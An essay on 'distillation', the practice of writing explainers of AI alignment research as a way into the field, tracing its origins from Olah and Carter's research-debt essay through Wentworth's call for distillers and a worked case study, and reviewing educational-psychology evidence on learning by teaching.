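# Writing explainers as a way into AI alignment research

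## What is distillation, and why were newcomers told to do it?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the theoretical work first appeared as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which newcomers could find hard to navigate. Since 2022, people who want to join the field have often been told to start by writing a clearer account of one piece of this research. Alignment researchers call this distillation. The result is an explainer, which is a post, article or tutorial about someone else's work.

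Machine-learning engineers use "distillation" for an unrelated technique, training one model on another model's outputs. Some alignment researchers also dislike the term and prefer "pedagogy" or "explaining", because distilling means removing things, while a good explanation usually adds examples, diagrams and repetition.

### Research debt

The idea came from outside alignment. In *Research Debt*, an essay in the online machine-learning journal Distill, Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017) compared a mature science to a mountain that every newcomer has to climb before adding a stone at the top. They thought most of the climb was unnecessary, though researchers tend to treat it as a rite of passage. They called the needless effort research debt, after the "technical debt" that programmers run up when they write code quickly and leave the tidying for later.

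Olah and Carter listed four forms of the debt, which LessWrong's topic page *Distillation and pedagogy* reproduces. First, often nobody has explained an important idea well. Second, an idea often remains in its rough first state because nobody has found the right analogy or language for it. Third, bad notation persists, which is why physicists still call an object with extra electrons "negative". Fourth, papers accumulate faster than anyone can filter them. Olah and Carter suspected that experts mostly experience the debt in this last form, as noise.

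Their case for reducing the debt is partly arithmetic. Suppose N researchers want to follow each other's work. Each spends effort a writing up an idea and effort b understanding each of the others' ideas, so one person's load is roughly a + bN. Writing more carefully raises a but lowers b for every reader, so in a large group it saves effort overall. When too few people do this, researchers specialise to keep their load manageable, and the field fragments. Olah's blog posts averaged more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saved about 30 hours in total.

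A newcomer's post has far fewer readers. If an explainer takes forty hours to write and has a hundred readers, it must save each of them an average of 24 minutes to make up for the writing time. It may still be worthwhile if the readers are senior researchers and the writer is a student, but only if it actually saves them that time.

The essay gives some reason to doubt that a student could write a distillation. Olah and Carter argued that a good explanation usually transforms the original idea rather than polishing it, and that this "can take just as much effort and deep understanding as the initial discovery". They thought one person writing a textbook could not clear a field's research debt, because no one has the energy to rework every idea from scratch. They also thought researchers could not hand the job to "less skilled non-experts". They wanted the distiller to be a recognised specialist,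 on a par with the theoretician or the research engineer. They found that many people wanted to do the work but almost nobody was doing it. In 2017 an aspiring distiller had no career path and few places to learn, and other researchers did not count the result as a contribution to research.

In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale (2025) still described explanation as falling behind new research and used the 2017 term for the gap.

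### The call for distillers

By early 2022 the essay was circulating in the effective altruism community, which supplied many of alignment's recruits and much of its money. That March, *Distillation and research debt* (Lizka, 2022) recommended it to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and described distillation as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. This definition is much looser than what Olah and Carter meant, since a second-year student can make a complex subject somewhat easier to understand without transforming it.

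A few weeks later John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher living on grants, posted *Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022), which most later advice goes back to. He wrote that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at putting their results in a form other people can follow, and that even the better writers lose a lot of time to it. He himself had taken about two months to explain and publish a result about abstraction after working out the rough mathematics, and he did not think much of the explanation. He still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

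Wentworth's remedy was a division of labour, with two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller picks published research and explains it without working for its authors. This person helps by adding the motivation for the work, new examples, the short intuitive story behind the mathematics, and an explanation of how that story bears on the intended application. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though Wentworth had a more technical audience in mind.

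An adjunct distiller works alongside a particular researcher or team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress. It can also speed up the research, since a good example sometimes helps the person who had the idea. Wentworth named Mark Xu as one such distiller, who had written up ideas of the established alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

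He expected adjuncts to be held back by the difficulty of finding someone to work with, and independent distillers by a lack of skill, above all in inventing examples while reading a mathematical argument and pulling out its central intuition. He also wanted people who could write or draw clearly and do most of the work of bridging the communication gap between researcher and reader. An adjunct would need to write decent things quickly, without perfectionism. Someone who meets these requirements is already well on the way to being a researcher.

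Wentworth's advice for getting started was simply to choose some research and distil it. Others can easily inspect the results, so a few good pieces could go straight into a grant application. Anyone who wanted an adjunct role should just ask researchers, which he thought people do too rarely. They could first prove themselves by distilling a researcher's public work, or by interviewing the researcher and writing that up. He also warned that beginners might need some practice before they produced very good distillations.

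Wentworth also believed, according to the post, that Xu had taken up distilling in order to do technical research later. Wentworth called this a pretty good strategy and expected it to be "a common pathway", but thought that people who specialised in distilling for the long term would end up better at it.

### From a job description to a first step

So Wentworth had described a skilled job, noted that some people would pass through it on the way to research, and set no entry requirement. Organisers who were looking for something for newcomers to do took up the last two points. The practice was in fact slightly older than the post:

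- In December 2021 the first trial of SERI MATS, a mentored fellowship that trains new alignment researchers (now just MATS), ended with each participant distilling and extending an existing piece of research, and Hubinger, the only mentor, used the results to decide who could go on to original work.
- In April 2022 a student group at Berkeley opened a distillation contest to anyone enrolled at a university, with prizes of up to $2,500, as it announced in EA UC Berkeley's *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022).
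- In August 2022 Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall launched a six-week practicum, described in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), in which groups of three or four people who had already taken an introductory alignment course would each write an explainer and discuss it.
- Early in 2023 the team behind an online question-and-answer site offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months, and in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) they recommended the work as "a great on-ramp for aspiring researchers".

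The purpose changed over time. Wentworth wanted explanations that researchers could use. The Berkeley organisers listed recruiting computer science students first among their aims and useful explainers last, qualified with "potentially". A LessWrong reader who later reviewed Wentworth's post pointed out that Wentworth had asked in the title for distillers, not distillations, and that contests and training exercises do not automatically produce distillers.

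Career guides also gave this advice. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) suggested that people curious about conceptual research, the more philosophical kind of alignment theory, try to absorb one researcher's way of seeing the problem, perhaps by reading and distilling some of that person's work. This would test whether they liked such work and might help them find a mentor. For mathematical research, he proposed spending about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it, or distilling it if that proved too hard. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, acknowledges Rogers-Smith's help and his guide in its career review *AI safety technical research*.

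Rogers-Smith recommended starting with distillation only in his section on theory, where he apologised more than once for not knowing much. He advised people heading for empirical work, which means experiments on machine-learning systems, to learn to build models and reproduce published papers, then release the code and maybe write a blog post about it. Anyone who took "start by distilling" as advice for the whole field was going further than he did.

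Explainers seemed to offer a way around the shortage of junior roles and mentors in theoretical research. Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation with junior theoretical roles in May 2022, and he described conceptual research as especially short of mentors. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* also named mentors' time as SERI MATS's tightest constraint and said the organisers would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. A beginner can write an explainer without a mentor, a laboratory or anyone's permission, and a busy mentor can read it in a few minutes. Few other activities open to outsiders in 2022 had both advantages.

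Newcomers took the call as meant for them. Someone who had studied chemistry for three years commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Call For Distillers* that distilling looked like a good way to learn about AI quickly "while being impactful", and asked where to find research worth distilling and good examples of distillation. Wentworth's post had not really answered these questions for a reader at that level, and Hallgren pointed the commenter to the practicum.

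### Three claims inside the advice

An explainer can help its readers whether or not the writer learns anything or gets a job. The advice to beginners, however, rests mainly on the benefits to the writer. It combines three claims about those benefits, and some can be true when others are false. A strong mathematics student might write an excellent explainer and impress a mentor while learning little. Another might learn a great deal but find that nobody is hiring.

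The learning claim is that writing an explainer teaches its author the field. It entered the discussion through readers like the chemistry student and Rogers-Smith's idea of absorbing a worldview. Wentworth did not make this claim; the practice he mentioned was practice at distilling. Olah and Carter had made a more modest point, that failing to explain an idea well is often a sign of not understanding it, which would make writing a way to find gaps in one's knowledge. Testimony from people who learned something while writing explainers cannot settle whether writing also fills those gaps, since almost anyone who spends 40 hours on a paper learns something. A proper study would take people of similar background, have some write an explainer while others spend the same hours on exercises, rereading or reproducing a result, and later test both groups on problems that neither has seen.

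According to the signalling claim, an explainer gives mentors and employers evidence of its author's ability. Wentworth's post reflects this claim in the grant application with sample pieces and the advice to prove oneself on a researcher's published work. The Berkeley organisers also had it in mind when they hoped to build "social capital" for promising students. What mentors and employers say they look for is evidence for or against this claim, and what they act on is stronger evidence. Whether they would be right to act on an explainer depends on whether people who write good explainers do good research more often than people who write poor ones.

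Last, the placement claim is that writing explainers leads to research positions that the author would otherwise have got later or not at all. This is the hardest of the three claims to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Xu is an example. By June 2022 he was working at the Alignment Research Center, the organisation Christiano directed, which looks like the pathway Wentworth described. But Xu had wanted to do research from the start, and someone able to write up Christiano's ideas might well have got the job without doing so. That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joined them rather than by what they did. Lists of successful people who once wrote explainers all have this problem, and they leave out everyone who wrote explainers and did not succeed. Better evidence would follow a whole group of beginners, including those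 who dropped out, and compare their careers with those of similar people who spent the time on something else. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on a paid writing fellowship with those who narrowly missed one would be better still, although with five places to give out it would take many rounds to learn much.

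## What does a beginner do when writing an explainer?

Wentworth's advice to beginners did not cover how to write an explainer, and there may be no agreed method. The LessWrong page *How to get people to produce more great exposition* includes the remark that "no one really knows how to produce great explanations". A sensible approach is to choose a source, rebuild its argument without looking at it, invent examples, search for unstated assumptions, write a draft, watch someone read it, and ask the original researcher to check it. The order is loose, since a writer whose example fails during drafting has to go back to the argument.

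The process of writing one explainer is unusually well documented. Shortly after his call for distillers, Wentworth (2022) posted a short mathematical argument in *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* and asked for someone to make it readable. Thomas Kwa did so in *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions* (2022). The two discussed the argument in public comments, and Kwa added notes on how long the work had taken.

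### Choosing a source

Wentworth had deliberately left out the examples, motivation and context that would normally make such a post readable. The post was a convenient source because it was short, its gaps were obvious, and Wentworth wanted to answer questions. Another reader offered $500 for a good explainer.

Kwa later thought that explaining other sources would have been a better use of his effort. Wentworth already wrote well and often by the standards of alignment researchers, so an explainer had less to add. Kwa recommended Paul Christiano's blog posts, which he called "somewhat famously opaque", and perhaps the most relevant academic papers. He also suspected that many of the most valuable explainers would come from talking to researchers about things they were too busy to write down. Few beginners can get those conversations, but a beginner can still look for a single argument, rather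 than a whole research programme, that has no good explanation yet and whose author answers messages.

### Rebuilding the argument

The beginner then puts the source away and writes out the argument from the beginning. This is much harder than following it line by line, and when the writer gets stuck, they go back to that part of the source.

Wentworth's argument concerns someone who has one goal and must choose a policy, or plan for how to act, without knowing which of several possible worlds they are in. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other available policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The result is that someone who chooses a Pareto-efficient policy acts as if they had given each world a probability and picked the policy with the best average payoff. If they learn something before acting, they also act as if they had updated those probabilities on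 what they learned. They can do this without knowing any probability theory, like the excellent poker player in Kwa's opening example, who has never studied it.

Numbers make the first half easier to see. Suppose there are two worlds and four policies, and write (4,0) for a policy that pays 4 in the first world and nothing in the second. Give the first world a weight between 0 and 1 and the second world the rest. The weighted average payoffs are then:

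| Policy | First world has weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| (3,3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0,4) | 3.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The policy (1,1) is never best, because (3,3) does better in both worlds. Economists say that (3,3) dominates it. Each of the other three is best for some weights. With weight p on the first world, (4,0) averages 4p and (0,4) averages 4(1 − p), so (3,3) is best whenever p is between 1/4 and 3/4. Someone who picks (3,3) acts as though the first world's probability were in that range, but the choice doesn't show where. Calling the weights probabilities is an interpretation, because, as Kwa warned readers, the argument establishes nothing about them except that they add up to 1, which is only a matter of scaling.

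The poker example also works for the second half. Suppose the opponent raises only when bluffing, in worlds with total weight 0.3, or when holding a strong hand, in worlds with total weight 0.1. In the remaining 0.6 they call or fold. Calling a raise wins 10 against a bluff and loses 20 against a strong hand, while folding wins and loses nothing. The player draws up a table with one entry for each thing the opponent might do. The entry for "raises" matters only in worlds where the opponent raises, so the other worlds drop out of the calculation. Calling is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 1 and folding is worth 0, so the player calls.

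Dividing that 1 by 0.4, the total weight of the worlds with a raise, gives 2.5, the expected winnings from calling given that the opponent has raised. The division doesn't change which action is best. So a player who only wants the best average over all worlds chooses, for each entry, the action with the best average over the worlds that fit what they see. Kwa worked through the same algebra with a table of restaurant reviews.

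### Finding the unstated assumption

Once an example works, the writer can try to break it. They could replace (3,3) and (1,1) with a single policy that yields (1.5,1.5), leaving a choice between (4,0), (0,4) and (1.5,1.5). Neither of the others dominates the new policy, since each does worse in one world. But no weights give the new policy the highest average. Its average is always 1.5, while one of the others always averages at least 2, because it yields 4 in a world with at least half the weight. The new policy is therefore Pareto-efficient but not optimal under any probabilities, so the first half of the result, as stated above, is false.

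The theorem requires that policies can be mixed. Tossing a fair coin to choose between (4,0) and (0,4) gives an expected 2 in each world, and (2,2) dominates (1.5,1.5). There are still no weights that select (1.5,1.5), but mixing makes it inefficient, so the theorem no longer has to account for it. On a graph with one axis for each world, the policies are points, and mixing fills in the space between them. A straight line can then touch the filled shape at any efficient point without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

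Neither Wentworth's post nor Kwa's mentions the condition that, for any two policies and any proportion, there must be a third policy whose payoffs are the mixture of theirs in that proportion. Anyone who can randomise between policies meets this condition. Wentworth wrote that Pareto optimality implies the weights exist and described this as part of the usual set-up. Kwa called it "a well-known result in economics". The condition does appear in *A fungibility theorem*, an older LessWrong post about the same mathematics, which credits the theorem to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong.

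The older post also differs from Wentworth's in a smaller way: it guarantees only that no weight is negative, while his has them all positive. If a world has weight zero and the player makes some observation only in that world, the last step of the poker calculation divides by zero. Positive weights always exist when the list of policies is finite and the policies can be mixed freely, but they may not exist when there are infinitely many policies.

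A third difficulty appears in the comments under *A fungibility theorem*, and the same numbers can illustrate it. Suppose someone chooses (4,0) over (3,3) on Monday and (0,4) over (3,3) on Tuesday. Each choice is efficient on its own, but no single set of probabilities fits both, because Monday's choice requires a weight of at least 3/4 on the first world and Tuesday's requires a weight of at most 1/4. Judging the whole plan resolves this. If the two menus are equally likely, the plan averages (2,2), and taking (3,3) both times would have been better in both worlds. So the theorem applies to complete plans, and someone who is only efficient one decision at a time may violate it.

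None of this refutes Wentworth's argument. He probably took the condition about mixing for granted, as would many readers who know the economics. But an explainer is for readers who don't, and a paragraph on (1.5,1.5) would have shown them what the result depends on. A beginner can find this example without advanced mathematics by changing the numbers until something fails.

### Examples the source did not have

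Kwa's explainer did fill a different gap. The title of Wentworth's post refers to several decisions, each made with different information, but the poker calculation needs only one decision. Kwa asked Wentworth why the set-up required more, did not understand the answer, and posted their exchange as a comment. Wentworth conceded that his explanation "wasn't very good" and tried again.

Wentworth replied that when an agent makes only one decision, an observer can describe it as caring directly about what it sees rather than about the world behind it. Someone who always picks the restaurant with the lowest rating may just like bad food. That description becomes unwieldy when the agent makes many decisions based on different information. He expected some patterns of behaviour to fit no goal at all, but admitted that he had no example to prove it.

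Kwa first proposed an example with ten possible worlds and three kinds of observation, and later marked its numbers as wrong. In the finished post he used a diner who picks the highest-rated restaurants on Grubhub, a delivery service, and the lowest-rated ones on Yelp, a review site. He conceded that even this diner might have a consistent goal, such as good delivery food and terrible service. With more conflicts like this, however, there may be no property of restaurants that the diner could be maximising.

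Kwa's counting argument guarantees behaviour that fits no goal only once the observations together carry more information than the state of the world does. In a footnote, he estimated that this would take around 10^125 decisions in our universe, though he thought the figure could perhaps come down. The guarantee is therefore of little use for any real agent. A reader of Wentworth's few lines on the subject could easily have missed this.

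Wentworth's *Distributed Decisions* explains the idea with a more everyday example. A group of friends want to watch a film together that evening and look for it in different places. Each acts on what they know and on what they expect the others to know and do. It is clear from the start that several decisions are needed, because no one has all the information.

### Watching readers and asking the author

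A commenter on *Call For Distillers* suggested recruiting technical writers from industry, who explain complicated products for a living. Technical writers make a habit of watching people use their instructions. In *Best Tech Writing Tip Ever*, Johnson (2007) described watching someone try to follow a guide he was writing. He thought he learned more in those 20 minutes than he would have from three days of checking and testing it himself.

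The method carries over to explainers with little change. The writer asks someone from the intended audience to read the draft while thinking aloud, and doesn't help them. *How to Make Your Article Change People's Minds or Actions* recommends doing this live over a video call and includes a sample advertisement offering a reader $10. It warns against substitutes such as asking a language model whether the article is persuasive or trying to guess every objection. The method can also help before there is a draft. *User interviews for everything* suggests listing possible headings in a document, with no text under them, and watching which ones readers try to open.

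An explainer should end by having the reader use the idea. Wentworth proposed a simple test for explainers of his post: readers have probably understood the idea if the post's title now makes sense to them as a description of it. A harder test would be to give readers the three policies (4,0), (0,4) and (1.5,1.5) and ask which a Pareto-efficient person could choose. Posting the draft and asking for criticism is easier than either test. Joyee, a Berkeley undergraduate, posted a first explainer on LessWrong and invited readers to be blunt. But comments rarely show the exact sentence where a reader gave up.

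Ordinary readers can tell a writer that a passage is confusing, but usually not that it is wrong. A misleading explanation may therefore do well in a reader test, so the original researcher should see the draft too. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* lists "very popular but misleading explanations" among the ways this kind of writing fails, and *Another call for EA distillers* includes being able to contact the author for clarification among the skills the job needs.

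Kwa sent Wentworth several drafts and discussed them with him. He does not mention in his notes trying the post on anyone else. Wentworth could catch misreadings of his argument, but he was unlikely to notice that the condition about mixing was missing, because he had left it out himself. He was also a poor judge of whether a newcomer could follow the text. The reader who had offered the $500 might have been able to judge this, but spent two hours on the two posts without reaching a verdict, and apologised to both men. Kwa had by then spent far more than two hours on the explainer.

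### Three days' work

Kwa estimated that the post took him about three days. He spent two to three hours of that understanding the mathematics, or roughly a tenth of the time if a day means eight hours. He estimated that Wentworth spent about two hours on the post.

Some of the nine tenths of the time that went into writing was also study, which matters to someone whose main aim is to learn the mathematics. Kwa could already follow the proof when he found that he did not see why it needed several decisions. Settling that during the writing took further questions, a faulty example and a better one. The two to three hours are therefore better read as the time it took to follow the argument than the time it took to understand it.

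The figures are also one person's recollection about one short post. Someone with less mathematics would need longer for the proof and probably for the prose. The organisers of the distillation practicum planned to give study a larger share of the time. They set aside two weeks for what makes a distillation useful and how to write one, then one week for understanding the material and two for writing. An applicant found this too theoretical and wanted to write something short in the first week, get feedback and refine it. Kwa's experience supports the applicant's view, since his hardest question came up only when he tried to explain the result.

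The arrangement was less impressive as a way to save the researcher's time. Wentworth had estimated that writing the explainer himself would take about a full day, or three to four hours if the idea had just come up in conversation and he felt like writing. So Kwa's three days saved him about six hours at best and one or two at worst. The other two days have to be justified by what readers or Kwa gained.

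Kwa was not happy with the result either. He thought the original point was fairly obvious and that he had used "way too many words" to explain it. After three days and several conversations, he still could not tell whether Wentworth saw something deeper in the mathematics than he did.

### Summary, explainer, critique and extension

People use "distillation" for kinds of writing that take quite different work. The easiest to write is a summary, which has to report a source's claims accurately and in proportion but doesn't have to explain the reasons for them. *Another call for EA distillers* describes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah's newsletter summaries as excellent distillations. A writer could summarize Wentworth's post in one sentence and take the proof on trust.

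The writer of an explainer needs to understand why each step holds well enough to illustrate it with an example of their own. They also need some idea of where a reader will get lost.

The writer of a critique must judge whether the argument is right and be ready to defend that judgement to the person who made the argument. The (1.5,1.5) example is the start of a critique. To complete it, the writer would also have to consider whether the systems Wentworth had in mind can randomise between policies, and how much of the result still holds if they cannot.

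Someone writing an extension has to find something new and know the literature well enough to recognise it as new. Here, they might prove that behaviour stops fitting any goal after far fewer than 10^125 decisions.

Hallgren, one of the practicum's two organisers, classified distillations differently, by how ambitious they are. In his account, the simplest put research into more intuitive language, so that newcomers need less background. More ambitious ones clarify a muddled concept or describe how different groups see a problem. The most ambitious apply the ideas of one research agenda to a problem from another, and usually end in a list of open questions. He thought even these weren't quite research, because they don't formalise or answer the questions.

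Hallgren's most ambitious kind of explainer is hard to start with because it requires a working knowledge of two agendas. Joyee, who cited his scheme as an influence, tried something close to it for a first attempt, examining what the machine-learning paper *Scaling Laws for Transfer* might mean for automating alignment research. A beginner can more safely explain one argument and include the counterexample. A beginner could have done this with Wentworth's post, and the counterexample needs only three pairs of numbers.

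## Does writing an explainer teach its author more than other ways of learning?

Nobody seems to have compared alignment newcomers who write explainers with similar newcomers who spend the same time on other study. But educational psychologists have run dozens of similar experiments on students, in research on "learning by teaching". Many of these experiments test non-interactive teaching, in which a student explains something to a person who isn't there, usually on video and sometimes in writing. Writing an explainer is much the same, at least until readers reply.

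In a typical experiment, students read a short text, then some explain it while others spend the same few minutes doing something else. Everyone takes a test, either immediately or about a week later. Researchers report the outcome as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. An effect of 0.2 would lift a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile, 0.5 to the 69th and 0.8 to the 79th.

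### Preparing to explain, and explaining

Someone who plans to write an explainer reads the source differently, and expecting to explain it may be enough to improve learning. Fiorella (2013), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy*, tested this in four experiments. Participants studied a paper lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in a siren's pitch as it passes. Some expected a test and others expected to teach, and some then recorded a short lecture. On an immediate test, those who had prepared to teach did better than those who had prepared for a test, with effect sizes of 0.59 in one experiment and 0.55 in another, and giving the lecture added nothing. After a week, the benefit of preparing to teach was gone, but the students who had given the lecture were ahead, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.90.

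Sources disagree about which students the 0.79 advantage was measured against. According to the summary of Fiorella's thesis, they had only prepared to teach. *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2021), a review of 25 articles, lists the 0.79 as an advantage over students who had neither prepared to teach nor taught. If the review is right, the number measures the combined effect of preparing and explaining.

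A meta-analysis by Kobayashi (2024) gives a clearer answer. It pooled the results of 14 studies that compared people who prepared to teach and then taught with people who only prepared. Teaching had an additional effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.60), so explaining does seem to help people learn more than preparation alone.

Kobayashi's *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (2019) pooled 28 studies of learning by teaching, and Kobayashi's *Interactivity* (2019) reanalysed the data to compare teaching face to face with teaching through a video or a text. Ribosa and Duran's *Do students learn what they teach when generating teaching materials for others?* (2022) is the closest to the case of explainers, because it pooled 62 comparisons from 23 articles in which students produced teaching materials for other people.

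| What students did | Compared with | Effect size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared to teach | Ordinary study | 0.35 | Kobayashi, 28 studies |
| Prepared, then taught | Ordinary study | 0.56 | Kobayashi, 28 studies |
| Prepared, then taught face to face | Ordinary study | 0.84 | Kobayashi, 4 comparisons |
| Prepared, then taught on video or in writing | Ordinary study | 0.48 | Kobayashi, 12 comparisons |
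| Taught after expecting to teach | Ordinary study | 0.48 | Kobayashi, 39 studies in all |
| Taught without having expected to | Ordinary study | −0.02 | Kobayashi, 39 studies in all |
| Created teaching materials | Any other activity | 0.17 | Ribosa and Duran, 62 comparisons |

The figure of −0.02 suggests that a newcomer who decides to explain a paper only after reading it may learn no more than someone who just studied it. A newcomer who picks the paper in order to explain it may learn a fair amount more. Fiorella and Mayer found this pattern within a single experiment in 2014, but several later experiments did not, and Lachner and colleagues suspect that most of those were too small to detect it. I would not rely on the pattern too heavily, since most of the evidence for it comes from comparing different experiments, but choosing a paper with an explainer in mind takes no extra work.

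Ribosa and Duran's estimate of 0.17 is much less encouraging. Videos and visual materials did considerably better than texts. Making materials had a significant benefit only when compared with activities that nobody expected to help much, not with other good study methods. Kobayashi (2023), in *Learning by creating teaching materials*, objected that the pool included students who may never have intended to teach anybody, and that some comparison groups had prepared to teach, which is already part of making the materials. Both problems could have lowered the estimate. But even the upper end of the confidence interval (0.04 to 0.31) is a modest gain, and correcting the comparison groups would not by itself show that explaining teaches more than a set of good exercises.

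### Writing, speaking and explaining to oneself

Most of the encouraging experiments had students talk to a camera. Hoogerheide, Deijkers and colleagues (2016), in *Gaining from explaining*, tested in two experiments whether writing works as well.

In the first study, 123 students at a Dutch university of applied sciences spent 12 minutes on a 1,930-word text about when a conclusion follows logically from two premises. They then had eight minutes either to do a short recall exercise and reread the text, or to explain it by hand to an imaginary novice. Half of each group had expected to explain and half had expected a test. All four groups averaged between 15.7 and 16.8 points out of 56. The students who wrote explanations reported putting in more effort, but their scores showed no clear gain. A scheduling error ruined the delayed test, the kind of test on which Fiorella's lecturers had scored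 higher.

The second experiment had 129 psychology undergraduates and did include a delayed test. Students had six minutes to reread, type an explanation or record a spoken one. Over the two tests, the rereaders averaged 22.0 points, the writers 23.5 and the speakers 25.3. Only the gap between speakers and rereaders was statistically significant. On harder problems that required students to apply the logic in a new form, the three groups did about equally well.

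Hoogerheide and colleagues concluded in their subtitle that learning improves from explaining on video, "not from writing", but their data support only a weaker claim. The writers did not differ significantly from the speakers either, and groups of about 40 are too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The reported effect sizes, 0.19 for writing and 0.43 for video, also look too low. Dividing the differences by the reported standard deviation gives 0.27 and 0.61, which fit the reported significance tests better. The plausible range for writing is then roughly −0.2 to 0.7.

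The writers were also short of time. On a scale from 1 to 9 for whether they had enough time, they averaged 2.9, while the rereaders averaged 6.7 and the speakers 7.1. Kwa had three days for one short post and did not have this problem, but the fair comparison is then with three days of doing something else.

Other experiments also found an advantage for speaking. In one that Lachner and colleagues review, on how combustion engines work, speakers beat writers by 0.67 on questions that required applying the material. In another, on a difficult immunology text, the advantage was 0.32. Writers also tend to address their imagined audience less than speakers do. In the 2016 experiment, words like "you" and "we" made up 5.4% of speakers' words and 2.2% of writers'. A beginner could easily test this by explaining the argument aloud into a phone before typing anything.

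Having a reader may not matter much to how much the author learns. Lachner and two colleagues had students write an explanation for a fictitious peer, write one for themselves, recall the text in writing, or do nothing relevant. In a field experiment with trainee teachers, those who explained the material to themselves did better than those who explained it to the peer, by 0.59 on questions about applying it. In the laboratory, no group did better than any other. An older experiment by Roscoe and Chi found a much larger advantage for self-explanation, 1.64 over explaining on video, but its groups differed in several other ways, including when they explained. If these results hold for research papers, a newcomer could get much of the learning by writing a page of private notes on why each step follows, without polishing them for a reader.

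Broader research on writing doesn't settle the question either. Hoogerheide and colleagues cite a 2004 meta-analysis by Bangert-Drowns and others, which found that writing essays and summaries usually brings only small gains. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, found a larger effect of 0.41 for students who generated the content of a text themselves, and the extra time they spent did not account for it. But the comparison group only read the text. Almost everyone who has studied the matter agrees that reading alone is a poor way to learn, so this result doesn't show that writing an explainer teaches more than other alternatives to reading.

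### Recall, gaps and readers

The account that gives explaining the least credit is that it makes people recall what they read, and the recall produces these benefits. Recalling information strengthens the memory of it. *Retrieval-Based Learning* (Karpicke, 2025) reviews the large body of research on this effect at length.

Koh, Lee and Lim tried to isolate the role of recall in *The learning benefits of teaching* (2018). After a lesson on the Doppler effect, one group lectured without notes, a second lectured from a script, a third wrote down whatever they could remember, and a fourth did arithmetic. According to the British Psychological Society, everyone took a surprise test with six open questions a week later. The group that lectured without notes beat the arithmetic group by 0.84, and the group that wrote down what they remembered beat it by 0.91. The script readers did markedly worse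 than both of those groups.

This makes recall a serious alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that explaining adds nothing beyond recall. Reading a script aloud involves hardly any explaining, as Lachner and colleagues point out, so the experiment had no group that truly explained without recalling. Recall alone also cannot account for some results. With the immunology text, students who explained beat students who practised recall by 0.36 on questions about applying the material, though with an easy text there was no difference. One experiment found a benefit from explaining when students kept the source in front of them, but three more with the same materials failed to replicate it. Ribosa and Duran found that students who made materials without access to the source learned more than those with full access. On either theory, a beginner would do better to put the paper away before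 writing.

A second possibility is that explaining exposes gaps in the author's understanding. Olah and Carter thought a failed explanation was often a sign of poor understanding, and two experiments by Fukaya in 2013 support this. University students who explained texts about everyday devices became better at judging how well they had understood the texts, but their comprehension scores did not improve. Knowing about a gap only helps someone who has a chance to fill it, and in most of these experiments the test comes straight after the explanation.

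Lachner and others therefore had some students explain a text on engines halfway through reading it and others only at the end. Those who explained halfway learned more, apparently because they checked their understanding more often. This is the best experimental support for Kwa's approach, since he found the main gap in his understanding while he was writing and could still ask Wentworth about it.

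According to the third account, writers learn by organising an idea for someone else. Picturing a reader leads them to add examples and connections that the source lacks, and they learn from making these additions. Experiments support the claim that the additions help. In one on the respiratory system, the number of elaborations in students' explanations statistically accounted for how much they learned, and students who also drew diagrams learned even more. People who mostly restate a text learn less from explaining it. This is a reason to expect an author to learn more from writing an explainer with a new worked example than from writing an accurate summary.

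The imagined reader's role is less certain. In one experiment, students who typed their explanations into a chat window with a profile picture addressed the recipient more often but scored no better. In two others, students who explained a problem over a webcam to a real person who only listened did worse than students who just studied it, by 0.70 and 0.60. Learning & the Brain's *“Teaching” Helps Students Learn* describes a similar result, in which students who taught a camera remembered more and felt less stress than students who taught live peers. By contrast, Kobayashi found a benefit of 0.84 for face-to-face teaching, though from only four comparisons. Live listeners may help when they ask questions and hinder when they stay silent, but this is a guess, since some experiments found a benefit without any questions.

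There is better evidence that criticism of a draft helps its author learn. In an experiment where students learned about solar cells, those who got feedback on their written explanations were better at applying the material than those who wrote without feedback, and the gain was associated with more coherent explanations. This fits the advice to send drafts to the original researcher, which may be the step that teaches the writer most.

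### From short texts to research papers

These students read a page or two of clear prose on an assigned subject, explained it for five or ten minutes with no audience, and answered questions about it. An alignment newcomer, by contrast, is trying to enter a field, works for days on a source that may be badly explained, and publishes the result under their name. Kobayashi warned in 2019 that artificial experiments leave out much of what happens in real teaching, such as responsibility for the learner and repeated attempts. Those might increase the benefit, but they might also make the writer nervous or keep them polishing sentences about things they already know.

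The immunology result suggests that explaining helps most when the text is hard, as most alignment theory is. But a person who understands very little of a text has nothing to elaborate on. In several experiments with students who knew little about the subject, explaining did no better than rereading or recall, and in one on the Doppler effect, the rereaders beat the explainers by between 0.55 and 0.65. In a study of electrical circuits, by contrast, the less knowledgeable students gained most, but they had already worked through two examples and a practice problem. It therefore seems sensible for the practicum to require an introductory course first, and for a newcomer to choose one argument they can nearly follow.

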